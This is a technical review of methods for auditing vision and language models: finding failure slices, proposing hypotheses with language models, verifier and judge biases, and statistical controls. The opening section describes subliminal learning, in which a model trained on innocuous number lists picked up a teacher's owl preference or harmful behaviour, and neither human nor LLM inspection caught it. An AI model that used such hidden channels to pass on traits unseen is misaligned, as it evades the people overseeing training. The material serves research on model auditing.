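Text can also carry information that no reader can find. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time, and the trained copy did so more than 60% of the time. In other experiments, training on number lists from a model that had been trained to behave harmfully made the copy more harmful.

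Neither manual inspection nor language models reliably detected the trait in the data. The effect usually disappeared when the two models started from different weights, which suggests that the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any good reader could decode.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let the first model (the teacher) differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta_T$. On an input $x$, this changes its output by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J(x)$ gives the effect of each weight on the output. Now train the copy (the student) to match the teacher's outputs by taking one small step to reduce the squared error. If $\Delta_S$ is the resulting change in the student's weights, then

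$$\Delta_S \propto \sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \propto \sum_x \lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student's weights therefore never move away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J(x)$ is different and the argument no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The calculation above assumes that the student is trained on the teacher's full outputs, whereas the owl experiment used only sampled numbers.

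Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that when a student model sees only text sampled from its teacher, it picks up the teacher's preference mostly from the few tokens that teachers with different preferences would have written differently. Ignoring those tokens during training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

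These tokens have nothing in common that a reader could notice, so finding them requires running the teachers. They are a good example of inputs that share only a model's response. The data as a whole can still be described simply as "numbers written by a model that was told to love owls", but only someone with a record of where each file came from could sort the files perfectly.

### Is anything unnameable in principle?

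Any group that a computer can pick out can be described in words, if only by the program that does it, but a useful description must also be short. A set of 1,000 images has $2^{1000}$ possible subsets, or about $10^{301}$. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are only $10^{40}$ ten-word strings, including meaningless ones. Even if every string picked out a different subset, nearly all subsets would need 75 words or more.

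Most of these subsets are arbitrary and do not need names. A failure slice that matters will recur in new data, so its members must have something in common. But what they share need not match a concept people already have.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models divide the world into different concepts, so each needs new words for the other's concepts. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that controlled their variety.

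In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught models coined words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. They added a vector for each word and trained only that vector on examples of the concept. They then asked the model to define the word and replaced the word with that definition in a prompt. If the definition produced the same behaviour, it had captured at least part of the word's learned meaning.

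This is close to the sorting test, with a model as the third party. The study also found some "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated to the coined word but that affect the model in the same way. So a description that works for a model may mislead a person. If language models both propose and verify descriptions in an audit, they could accept such a description and leave the engineer looking for the wrong thing.

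A coined word is therefore useful only if people or other models can learn to apply it. It could help with visible features that lack a short name. For example, an engineer could invent a word for a pattern of glare, show colleagues twenty examples, and check whether they recognise it in new photographs. A new word wouldn't help anyone see mild compression, which already has a name, "JPEG quality 85".

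### Reading records instead of pixels

In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) assume that the causes of bias leave traces in text such as logs, reports and file headers. Their method has one version for captions and reports and another for technical records.

The first version averages the vectors of the correctly classified images in a class and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones. It then retrieves the sentences that best match the difference, and a language model turns them into hypotheses about what the classifier relies on. Because the method looks for features of the correctly classified images, it can find features whose absence causes errors, such as a chest tube. In one test, the classifier detected about 98% of the pneumothorax cases grouped as having tubes and 31% of those grouped as lacking them.

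LADDER can also work with full sentences, which can describe patterns that a list of keywords would miss. In an artificial dataset, every image of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while in the other class the boxes were in random positions. The keywords "yellow", "red" and "box" would not reveal this shortcut, but the language model identified it from captions that described the arrangement.

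The version for technical records converts each patient's data and scan header into text. A language model proposes attributes that are common among the correctly classified images, and the auditor tests them against the recorded values. On mammograms, this method found that accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and by 10 points between two values of "photometric interpretation", a setting that specifies whether low pixel values should appear white or black.

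Doctors would not normally notice that setting, because viewing software corrects for it. A classifier that receives the raw numbers might get one group of scans with light and dark reversed relative to the other. This reversal could explain the 10-point difference, but so could a difference between the machines that use each setting.

The language model may not have been necessary here. The records had so few fields that an auditor could have found both differences by counting errors for each value. Language models are more useful for free text and for combinations of attributes.

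An audit of records also depends on what someone recorded. In LAION, only about 2% of the images, or 40 million, have camera data. Where records are missing, an auditor could train a classifier to estimate the JPEG setting or camera type, as Ramos and colleagues did. The auditor could then test the classifier's predictions like any recorded attribute, allowing for its mistakes.

An audit can miss the right attribute even when it is recorded. The X-ray audit by Liu and colleagues compared groupings based on images, reports, scan records and combinations of these. Each score was the share of a group's ten most strongly assigned images that belonged to the planted failure slice. When the classifier failed on side views because its training data contained few of them, records alone scored 0.91 and images alone scored 0.62. This is unsurprising, since the records include the view.

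The records also stated the view in a second experiment, where wrong training labels made the classifier fail on frontal views. Records alone scored 0.36, and more than half of the runs produced no valid group. Taking all the misclassified images would have scored 0.67. Liu and colleagues explain that the wrong labels also caused errors on normal X-rays, which made up most of the test images, so the groups that formed around the few abnormal X-rays were unstable. Combining records with radiologists' reports raised the score to 0.74. All the methods improved when the planted slice made up 30% of the test images instead of 20%.

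## Familiar explanations come first

An audit can test only features that have been proposed, and in many audits a language model proposes them. The model writes text that is likely to come after its instructions. If an engineer asks why a detector might miss bicycles, it will probably list darkness, small size and objects that block the view, because people have often written about those problems. Many of these suggestions are right. But the model will rarely list an explanation that people rarely write down, and the verifier won't test explanations that aren't listed.

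Repeating the question raises the chance of getting the right explanation only slowly. If each answer has a 1% chance of including it, the chance that at least one of ten independent answers does is $1-0.99^{10}$, or slightly under 10%. It takes 69 answers to reach a 50% chance.

### Where the hypotheses come from

The cheapest source is the task itself. Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, in *Classifier-to-Bias*, gave a language model only a description of the task and the names of the classes. For "birdhouse", the model listed attributes such as shape, with values such as rectangular and spherical, and wrote a caption for each value. A search then retrieved 20 images per caption, either from the web or from a large image collection. If $A(b)$ is the classifier's accuracy on birdhouses with the value $b$, and the attribute has $n$ values, then the score for $b$ is

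$$\phi(b)=A(b)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b'\neq b}A(b').$$

A negative score means the classifier does worse on that value than on the others. One classifier had a negative score for spherical birdhouses.

The language model receives no information about the classifier, so it would propose the same hypotheses for any classifier with the same classes. It would miss a shortcut peculiar to one hospital's equipment unless people had already written about it. In the HiBug2 experiments, a shared list of hypotheses would have suited the object detectors better than the image classifiers. Chen and colleagues compared the worst tenth of each model's slices, and the average overlap was 86% among the four detectors but only 31% among the three classifiers.

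Guimard and colleagues tested their method on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and on ImageNet-X, a set of photographs labeled for factors such as orientation. They counted an annotated bias as real if accuracy differed by more than five points between images with and without the attribute. The table compares the method with B2T, which takes keywords from the captions of misclassified images.

| Method and dataset | Found | Found, but in the wrong direction | Missed |
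|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-to-Bias, CelebA (web search) | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| B2T, CelebA | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| Classifier-to-Bias, ImageNet-X (image collection) | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |
| B2T, ImageNet-X | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |

On ImageNet-X, Classifier-to-Bias got the direction wrong as often as right, so an engineer could learn little from even a well-chosen attribute. Guimard and colleagues mainly blame the search, which often retrieved images that did not fit the caption.

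B2T missed even more, although it analyses actual failures. This comparison probably favours the language model, because a hypothesis counted only if its wording closely resembled the annotators' label. A language model's name for an attribute is more likely to resemble that label than a word from a caption is.

Candidate failures can also come from a fixed list. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audits models that generate images from text. Its system, FailureAtlas, combines 758 entities, such as "dog", with 437 attributes and requests 25 images of each combination. A vision-language model checks the images, and a combination counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the checks succeed. For the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search found about 247,000 failing combinations, far more than anyone would think to suggest.

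The list also limits what the search can find. It leaves out proper names and narrow concepts, so it includes "tower" but not "Eiffel Tower". Each combination has one entity and at most two attributes, so the search can't test a red bird on a green branch.

A language model also removed implausible pairs, which were about half of the total, judging by the published counts. For the generator SDXL Turbo, 667 entities passed the first stage. Combining them with the 437 attributes would give 291,479 pairs, but FailureAtlas tested only 150,170. A model that depends on familiar patterns probably fails most often on implausible pairs.

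The third source is the data. HiBug2 prompts a vision-language model to describe how pairs of images from the dataset differ and to name features that would make the task difficult, such as those that make two similar classes hard to tell apart. It uses the audited model's errors only afterwards, to find combinations of tags with poor results. The method therefore misses features that neither prompt elicits, as well as failures that occur fewer than ten times in the validation set.

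To fill the second gap, HiBug2 predicts further failures in two ways. It asks a language model for likely failures without telling it anything about the audited model, or it takes a failure it has already found and swaps one tag for a similar one. The first method worked better for image classification, where performance was 18.4% lower on the slices it predicted, compared with 7.6% for swapped tags. Swapping tags worked better for object detection, where performance was 64.6% lower, compared with 18.0% for the first method.

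GH-ESD, the region-based method of Zhang and colleagues, also draws hypotheses from captions of the data. But a language model chooses what the captions describe, so familiar ideas shape these hypotheses too. The verifier can still reject them, because it scores how well each region fits a hypothesis and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars", an obvious guess, and kept "suitcases that will not close".

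GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the failure slices in its benchmark, compared with 71% for HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. However, three computer vision researchers had defined those slices after studying the errors, and the benchmark replaces all other errors with correct answers. It therefore contains only failures that experts had recognised and named. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed hypotheses and also judged whether they matched.

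### An agent that tests its own explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to run experiments on a vision model. Given a concept such as "teddy bear", SAIA looks for features that raise or lower the vision model's score even though the concept is present.

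SAIA writes a list of hypotheses and then Python code to test them. The code can retrieve the dataset images with the highest scores, generate new images, edit one feature of an existing image, summarise what several images have in common, and get the audited model's score for any image. SAIA revises its list after each experiment until it reaches a conclusion, such as that the audited model gives higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings.

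A second stage checks the conclusion. Another instance of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. An image generator produces the images, and the audited model scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts a new round. In the teddy bear example, pictures of children interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA changed its explanation. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

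To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with planted reliances of 18 kinds. These cover colour, material, setting, the state of the object (such as an open umbrella), and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that decides whether the planted attribute is present. If $d(x)$ is the detector's score for an image $x$ that contains the object, the combined model returns

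$$s(x)=\begin{cases} d(x) & \text{if the attribute is present,}\\ (1-\alpha)\,d(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The main experiments used a strong reliance ($\alpha=0.9$) and a weaker one ($\alpha=0.5$).

Li and colleagues measured how often SAIA's description correctly predicted whether a new image would score high or low. Accuracy rose over the rounds and exceeded that of three other methods, including the best of ten agents that did not revise their conclusions. So feedback from the audited model helped more than repeated guessing. The advantage was moderate. When GPT-4 compared descriptions with the planted truth, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong reliances.

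The benchmark contains only failures that have names. For colour, material, setting and state, the second model is SigLIP, a CLIP-type embedding guided by a phrase such as "a red bus". For age and gender, it is a face classifier with fixed categories. SAIA's success on these models is no evidence that it would find a reliance on mild compression or on an unnamed pattern of glare. The names may also be inexact, since SigLIP might respond to a white bus beside a red car as well.

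SAIA's instructions narrow the search further. They suggest looking at context, demographics, technical factors such as lighting, and spurious correlations. Their two examples are preferences for white dogs and for surfboards on beaches, and the benchmark includes both white objects and beach settings.

### Reliances that contradict stereotypes

Some of the planted reliances match stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the apron. Others reverse them, so that the apron detector responds more strongly to men or the glasses detector responds more strongly to young people. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for the reversed models, though they improved over the rounds.

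Li and colleagues think the likely reason is the language model's priors, the expectations it learned in training. These priors may limit which hypotheses the agent proposes and introduce confirmation bias.

The image generator could also be responsible. When SAIA requested "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always produced a man. In one audit of a tie detector that preferred men, Li and colleagues replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA always found the preference, but it took more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. This makes sense, because gender can't explain differences between scores if every picture shows a man. With a detector that prefers women, the same pictures would all score low, and SAIA would still have no pictures of women to compare them with.

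The lower scores therefore don't show how much of the problem lies with the language model. Checking whether the right attribute ever appeared on SAIA's lists would help separate the two causes.

SAIA also audited two widely used models. It reported that CLIP recognises scientists partly by traditional laboratory settings, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. On real photographs, YOLOv8's average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. Li and colleagues present these dependencies as previously undocumented, but a person might guess both before running any experiment.

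### Failures with two causes

Ten further models each relied on two attributes. Five required both, such as a bench detector that responds fully only to wooden benches on beaches. For the other five, either attribute was enough. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that required either. A version of SAIA without self-reflection never found both.

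Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did worse on the "or" cases because it stops after finding one attribute. But SAIA found exactly one attribute in only one of those five models and neither attribute in three.

Another explanation is that when an image contains both causes in an "or" model, removing one at a time reveals neither. Take a picture of a wooden bench on a beach. If SAIA changes only the wood to metal, the score stays high because of the beach. If it changes only the beach to a city, the score stays high because of the wood. In an "and" model, either edit would lower the score. For the "or" bench detector, SAIA concluded that the model preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", a familiar type of bench that is often wooden. Starting with a metal bench in a city and adding one attribute at a time would have revealed both causes.

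### When the image contradicts what is usual

Priors can also affect how the auditor describes an image. Suppose a classifier fails on strawberries of unusual colours. If the captioner describes a blue strawberry as red, the audit loses the detail that explains the failure.

Studies seem to disagree about how often vision language models report the familiar version of an altered image. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo. Leading models at the time counted correctly in only 17% of cases on average. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured everyday objects and reversed the relative sizes of others. When asked about the object in the picture, three fairly small models were right 82% to 94% of the time.

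The wording of the question explains part of the difference. Golovanevsky and colleagues asked models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" When the picture showed a recoloured object, accuracy on the second question was only 38% to 47%, because the models often gave the colour in the image. The image overrode the models' knowledge, which is the opposite of the error that Vo and colleagues found.

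*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five models and looked for its cause. Answers from memory depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the input. Switching these heads off made 68% to 96% of the answers from memory change to match the image, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers based on the image. So for colour, these models report the image by default and need extra processing to answer from memory. The experiments included only cases where a model could give either answer, depending on the question.

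The task matters too, since colour is easier to read from an image than a count is. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five tasks and found counting the hardest. They also tested whether models were unable to answer or were able to but relied on memory. For example, before asking how many legs a three-legged peacock had, they showed the model other animals with the correct counts. Across all five tasks, 16 such examples raised the largest model's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones, so the model evidently could read many of the altered images correctly.

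Counting shows both problems at once. With examples, a 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered images but lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. A simple calculation can account for this. Suppose the model answers from memory with probability $\pi$ and otherwise counts, with accuracy $a$. Memory is right for ordinary animals and wrong for altered ones, so

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}}=\pi+(1-\pi)a,\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{altered}}=(1-\pi)a.$$

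If the examples lower $\pi$ by $\delta$, accuracy rises by $\delta a$ on altered images and falls by $\delta(1-a)$ on ordinary ones. The two changes imply that the model relied on memory about 40 points less often and was right about 82% of the time when it counted. The larger model's changes of +29.4 and −6.3 points also give 82%.

Examples don't reliably improve counting itself. They helped less with animals that had four or five legs, and they did not consistently help models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where the models had no memory of an animal to mislead them.

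Backgrounds may explain more of the disagreement. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points in Vo and colleagues' tests, while Golovanevsky and colleagues had searched for objects on white backgrounds from the start. Some test images are also unclear. *CounterCount* (2026) criticises a similar benchmark, CDH-Bench, for including ambiguous ones.

A verifier should therefore ask about "this image", and including examples with unusual answers may help with counts. Longer reasoning is a less dependable remedy, since Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer and then declined. Cropping or zooming might also help, and *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces a test that changes the view but keeps the image and question fixed. But an auditor can use all these remedies only after it has identified what to ask.

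### Looking beyond the first ideas

Self-reflection can remove a wrong explanation, but the same language model generates the next one. The check also depends on generated images, which is a weakness if the image generator has the same biases. Li and colleagues found that SAIA's hypotheses about a single model were more varied than the descriptions of all 130 planted reliances. This makes repetition less of a concern, but the hypotheses could still all be familiar ones.

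SPELUNKA, the retrieval audit described earlier, compares frequencies for every object and descriptor in the captions instead of asking a language model for explanations. In one test, Parent and colleagues ranked photographs of faces by how well they matched "person". For one model, Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 percentage points and neckties by 6.2. A language model asked to list possible biases might have suggested the first, but probably not the second. Parent and colleagues could check 15 such shifts on another dataset, and 14 were in the same direction.

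This search can instead miss features that the captioner rarely mentions. SPELUNKA uses at most 2,000 images per concept and ignores anything mentioned fewer than ten times. If the captioner mentions a feature in only 5% of the images that contain it, the feature would have to appear in about 200 images to reach ten mentions. The instructions for extracting items from captions also limit each item to two words, which rules out "red bird on a green branch".

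An auditor can also ask for hypotheses before and after showing the data. The closest test of this is the GH-ESD comparison described earlier, in which general knowledge did well and adding captions improved the result. General knowledge is not always so useful. In a test of MultiMon, another audit method, a language model without the data found only 2 of 14 failures.

The auditor should collect the first list before showing the language model any data, because an image can change a model's answer about what is usual, as it did with the recoloured strawberries. The auditor should collect the second list in a separate conversation that does not include the first. Similarly, one of SAIA's tools describes generated images without access to the current hypotheses. Explanations that appear only on the second list probably came from the data. An explanation on both lists still needs testing, because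 the language model might have proposed it whatever the data contained.

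## When the check repeats the mistake

A verifier can't reject a false hypothesis if it makes the same mistake as the component that proposed the hypothesis. In a hypothetical example, a classifier looks for pedestrians in 1,000 photographs that each contain one. The pedestrian carries a walking cane in 100 of the photographs, a closed umbrella in another 100, and neither in the other 800. The classifier misses 40% of the people with canes and 5% of everyone else, or 85 people in total. The captioner often mistakes canes for umbrellas, so the proposer suggests that the classifier fails on people carrying closed umbrellas. Each of the usual checks could confirm this false hypothesis.

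### One false hypothesis, three checks

The easiest check is to have a language model pick out the captions that mention an umbrella. Suppose the captioner writes "umbrella" for 80 of the 100 umbrellas and 60 of the 100 canes. The classifier misses 28 of these 140 people, an error rate of 20%, compared with 6.6% for the rest. The true error rate for people with umbrellas is 5%. The language model reads the same captions as the proposer, so it cannot detect that some of the "umbrellas" are canes. A tablecloth invented in the captions would also pass this check.

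CLIP can check the hypothesis without captions. VisDiff scores how well each image fits the proposed phrase and calculates an AUC, which here is the chance that a missed pedestrian fits "person with a closed umbrella" better than a detected one. If CLIP recognised umbrellas perfectly, the AUC would be 0.48, because umbrellas are slightly rarer among the missed pedestrians. But if CLIP gives canes and umbrellas the same high score, the AUC rises to 0.68 and the hypothesis passes, because people with either object make up 45 of the 85 missed pedestrians and 155 of the 915 detected ones. B2T's keyword score would rise for the same reason. *RadDiff* describes the same kind of CLIP check for X-rays, where confusing two thin objects, such as a tube and a wire, could have the same effect.

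*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* compared three verifiers that ranked descriptions from the same caption-based proposer. On the hardest image sets, the verifier that read captions scored 0.31, a vision-language model that looked at each image scored 0.38, and CLIP scored 0.61, where 1 would mean the top-ranked description was always right. The paper attributes CLIP's advantage mainly to its continuous scores, since the other two verifiers could answer only yes or no. The result therefore doesn't show that CLIP recognises more in an image.

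A benchmark can also hide an embedding's mistakes if its images were selected using an embedding. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) built part of their benchmark in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* by using CLIP to select the 100 driving images that best matched a phrase. If CLIP selected images of canes for "umbrella", a verifier that also confuses the two would look correct. Truetsch and colleagues inspected the image sets by hand and discarded those with too many wrong matches, which limits the problem.

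An image generator can supply new pictures instead. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) had a captioner describe the images a classifier got wrong. A generator then drew more images from those descriptions, to test whether the new images caused more errors than expected. *PRIME* (2023) describes a similar check with 50 generated images per caption. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) used the results of each round to choose which attributes to draw next, because there were too many combinations to test them all.

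All of this assumes that the generator draws what the prompt describes. Closed umbrellas are thin and often have a curved handle, so the generator may draw something like a cane instead. If it does so in 60 of 100 pictures, the classifier would miss about 24 of those 60 people and 2 of the other 40, and the 26% error rate would again seem to confirm the hypothesis. A true hypothesis can also fail the check. If the generator can't draw canes properly, the classifier may do well on its pictures of "a person with a cane".

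Editing real photographs has the same weakness. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tried to recolour single objects in everyday photographs. After seven rounds of improvements, human reviewers accepted only 70 of 100 edits. In 16 of the 30 rejected pictures, the change was not visible. Seven contained another object like the recoloured one, and in another seven the edited object did not look like what it was supposed to be.

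Wiles and colleagues also tested their findings with other generators and on real images from Google Image Search, and the failures recurred. For the pedestrian classifier, an engineer could collect real photographs of closed umbrellas and look through them before running the classifier. The error rate would be about 5%, which would show that the hypothesis was false.

### Judges that follow the text

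A vision-language model that looks at each photograph could recognise the canes, but it may still agree with the hypothesis or caption in its prompt. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Park and colleagues took correct answers about images and altered a visual detail, such as a colour, count or position, but kept the reasoning plausible. A judge erred if it failed to score the correct answer above the altered one. Park and colleagues also asked the judge directly about the detail to find out whether it had misread the image.

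| Judge | Errors | Judge misread the image | Judge read the image correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after extra training | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

In more than half of their errors, the two original judges could answer the direct question correctly but did not apply that answer when grading. The split is approximate, because a judge can guess the right answer. The judges are also small models, and stronger ones may make fewer errors of both kinds.

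When Park and colleagues damaged both the reasoning and the visual detail, the original judges picked the correct answer more than 80% of the time. When only the visual detail was wrong, accuracy was over ten points lower. The judges evidently relied a good deal on whether the text made sense. This is a particular problem for audits, because a language model usually writes the hypotheses, and they nearly always make sense.

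The extra training used about 3,000 examples in which the judge had to rank a correct answer first, an answer with a visual error second, and an answer with both a visual error and faulty reasoning last. It reduced both kinds of error, but the test used the same kind of altered answers as the training, so the gain may be smaller in an audit.

Changing the order of the steps may help without training. Kumar and colleagues instructed a judge to describe the images, list the claims in each answer, compare the claims with its description, and only then give a score. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on 500 comparisons of edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 reasoning problems, though the second gain could easily be chance. An audit can go further by asking "What is this person holding?" in a separate conversation that contains neither the caption nor the hypothesis. A verifier that recognises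 canes would then see no mention of an umbrella that might sway it, but one that mistakes canes for umbrellas would still answer incorrectly.

### Did the judge ignore the image or miss the detail?

An auditor might test a verifier by changing the image and checking whether its answer changes. Khanbayov and Kurban show why the result is hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a line of reasoning about a chart wrongly states that the tallest bar is blue. A judge grades this reasoning with the original chart and with four other images: a re-saved copy of the chart, a blank image, an image from an unrelated question, and a version of the chart in which the tallest bar really is blue. Only the last makes the statement true, so a judge that relies on the chart should change its verdict there and keep it for the re-saved copy. Their score measures the difference:

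$$\text{VGS}=P(\text{verdict changes after the edit})-P(\text{verdict changes after re-saving}).$$

A judge scores 0 whether it ignores the image or looks at it and misses the edit. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound.

To tell the two apart, they also give the judge the *original* chart with two versions of the reasoning, one right and one wrong about the bar. If both sound equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can't prefer the right one more than half the time. Let $D$ be the share of cases in which the judge prefers it, $\pi_1$ the chance that the judge reads the detail correctly in the original image, and $\pi_2$ the same chance for the edited image. Assume that the verdict depends only on whether the judge's reading matches the claim, and that a judge that misreads the original never happens to see exactly the false value. Then $D=\pi_1$, and the verdict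 changes after the edit with probability $\pi_2$. If re-saving changes the verdict with probability $\Delta_{\text{null}}$, it follows that

$$\pi_1-\pi_2=D-\text{VGS}-\Delta_{\text{null}}.$$

For example, when Qwen3-VL-8B graded reasoning about which state a map highlighted, its VGS was only 0.36, but $D$ was 0.73 and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ was 0.05. By this calculation, the judge read the original maps correctly about 32 percentage points more often than the edited ones, though this is a rough estimate from 22 maps.

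Khanbayov and Kurban ran nine other judges on four datasets, which gave 36 combinations. An auditor who rejected every judge with a VGS below 0.20 for not using the image would reject a judge with $D$ above one half in six of these combinations. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of the edits it should have been able to read.

Some of the six cases are weaker than they look. On the map questions, judges that received no image reached a $D$ of up to 0.64, so one half is not a safe limit there. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-Vision, which preferred the right reasoning for every map but had a VGS of 0. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between verdicts. Because the cut-off hid this response, the case is little evidence of whether the edit was visible. Khanbayov and Kurban also expected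 larger changes to a bar to alter more verdicts, but for three of four judges they did not.

Four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases when the image was replaced with a blank one, but in only 57% when it was replaced with an unrelated one. For four general-purpose open-weight judges, the figures were 24% and 41%. A test with only a blank image would make the proprietary judges seem more attentive to an image's content than they are, because they react partly to having no image. The model that Kumar and colleagues tested was also less consistent with unrelated images than with a grey square, probably because it described the wrong scene accurately and then found that nothing matched.

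For an audit, the test on original images is simpler and more relevant, because the verifier will work on unedited photographs. An engineer could show the verifier 50 photographs of people with canes and ask it to choose between "carrying a cane" and "carrying a closed umbrella". If it often chooses the umbrella, it can't verify this hypothesis, however well it does on other tests.

### Controls for chance

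Even a verifier that reads every image correctly will pass some false hypotheses by chance. If an audit tests 60 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing, three will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{60}$, or about 95%.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives $0.05/60\approx0.0008$. This keeps the chance of even one false pass below 5%, but it also rejects many true hypotheses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

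$$p_{(i)}\leq\frac{i}{M}\,q.$$

It then accepts the first $i$ hypotheses. Under standard conditions, the expected share of false hypotheses among those accepted is at most $q$.

The auditor also needs data that the proposer has not seen. If 5 of the 20 misclassified images in a proposer's sample happen to contain dogs and none of the 20 correctly classified ones do, the proposer will probably suggest that the model fails on images with dogs. Testing that hypothesis on the same 40 images would count the coincidence as evidence for it.

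An early system for comparing collections of text used these controls only in part. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 propose 60 hypotheses per comparison. A second language model judged which texts fitted each hypothesis, and the system kept those with a p-value below 0.001. At that threshold, 60 false hypotheses should yield only 0.06 false passes on average. But the proposer and the automatic verifier used the same half of the data, while the other half was reserved for human raters.

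The system produced 3,296 findings. The researchers picked 21 for human checking, partly because these seemed likely to pass, and 13 survived a Benjamini–Hochberg correction with $q$ at 10%. In all five examples they discuss in detail, the automatic verifier found a larger difference than the raters did. For instance, the verifier measured a difference of 0.38 in how often two groups of airline reviews mentioned a lack of legroom, while the raters measured 0.16. The reused data and the model's own mistakes may each explain part of this gap.

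*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) applies the controls more fully. Its method compares a language model before and after a change, such as training it to forget the Harry Potter books. One model reads 20 responses from each version and proposes a difference. A second model, the discriminator, receives that hypothesis and an unlabeled response, and rates which version probably wrote it. The prompts used to propose and test hypotheses don't overlap, and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

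For the Harry Potter model, none of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed. At an uncorrected 5% significance level, about seven would have passed by chance if all were false. On another set of prompts, which asked the models to complete sentences, an average of 10 out of 50 hypotheses passed, so the two versions did differ.

Strict controls also hide small effects. Pope and colleagues calculate that with 400 ratings per hypothesis, the strongest of 135 hypotheses needs an AUC of about 0.60 to pass if no others do, and with 80 ratings it needs 0.72. The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the discriminator. When they edited a model's factual knowledge, an average of 29 hypotheses per prompt set passed with one discriminator, but only 14 and 17 with two others.

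A hypothesis can also pass this test without naming the change correctly. In one experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt a persona, such as someone interested in music, and looked for the difference using prompts on other subjects. Nearly all the hypotheses passed, but only about 65% named the persona. Most of the others described related but less specific traits. A hypothesis passes if the discriminator can use it to tell the two versions apart, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that not every part of it need be accurate.

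### Rerunning the audit with shuffled labels

A correction formula covers the tests, but an audit also involves sampling images, writing captions and choosing what to propose. To include these steps, the auditor can shuffle the labels that mark which images the audited model got wrong, then rerun the whole audit. Shuffling within each class preserves the number of errors per class but breaks any link between errors and image content, so any hypothesis that passes does so by chance. If the real audit yields 12 hypotheses and the shuffled audits yield three on average, about a quarter of the 12 may be false. The proposer has to run again after each shuffle; otherwise the shuffled audits would leave out its search for patterns that happen to fit.

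Benchmarks for describing image sets have a similar setting, the "purity" parameter described by Truetsch and colleagues. At a purity of zero, half of the images in each set swap places with images in the other, so no systematic difference remains between the sets.

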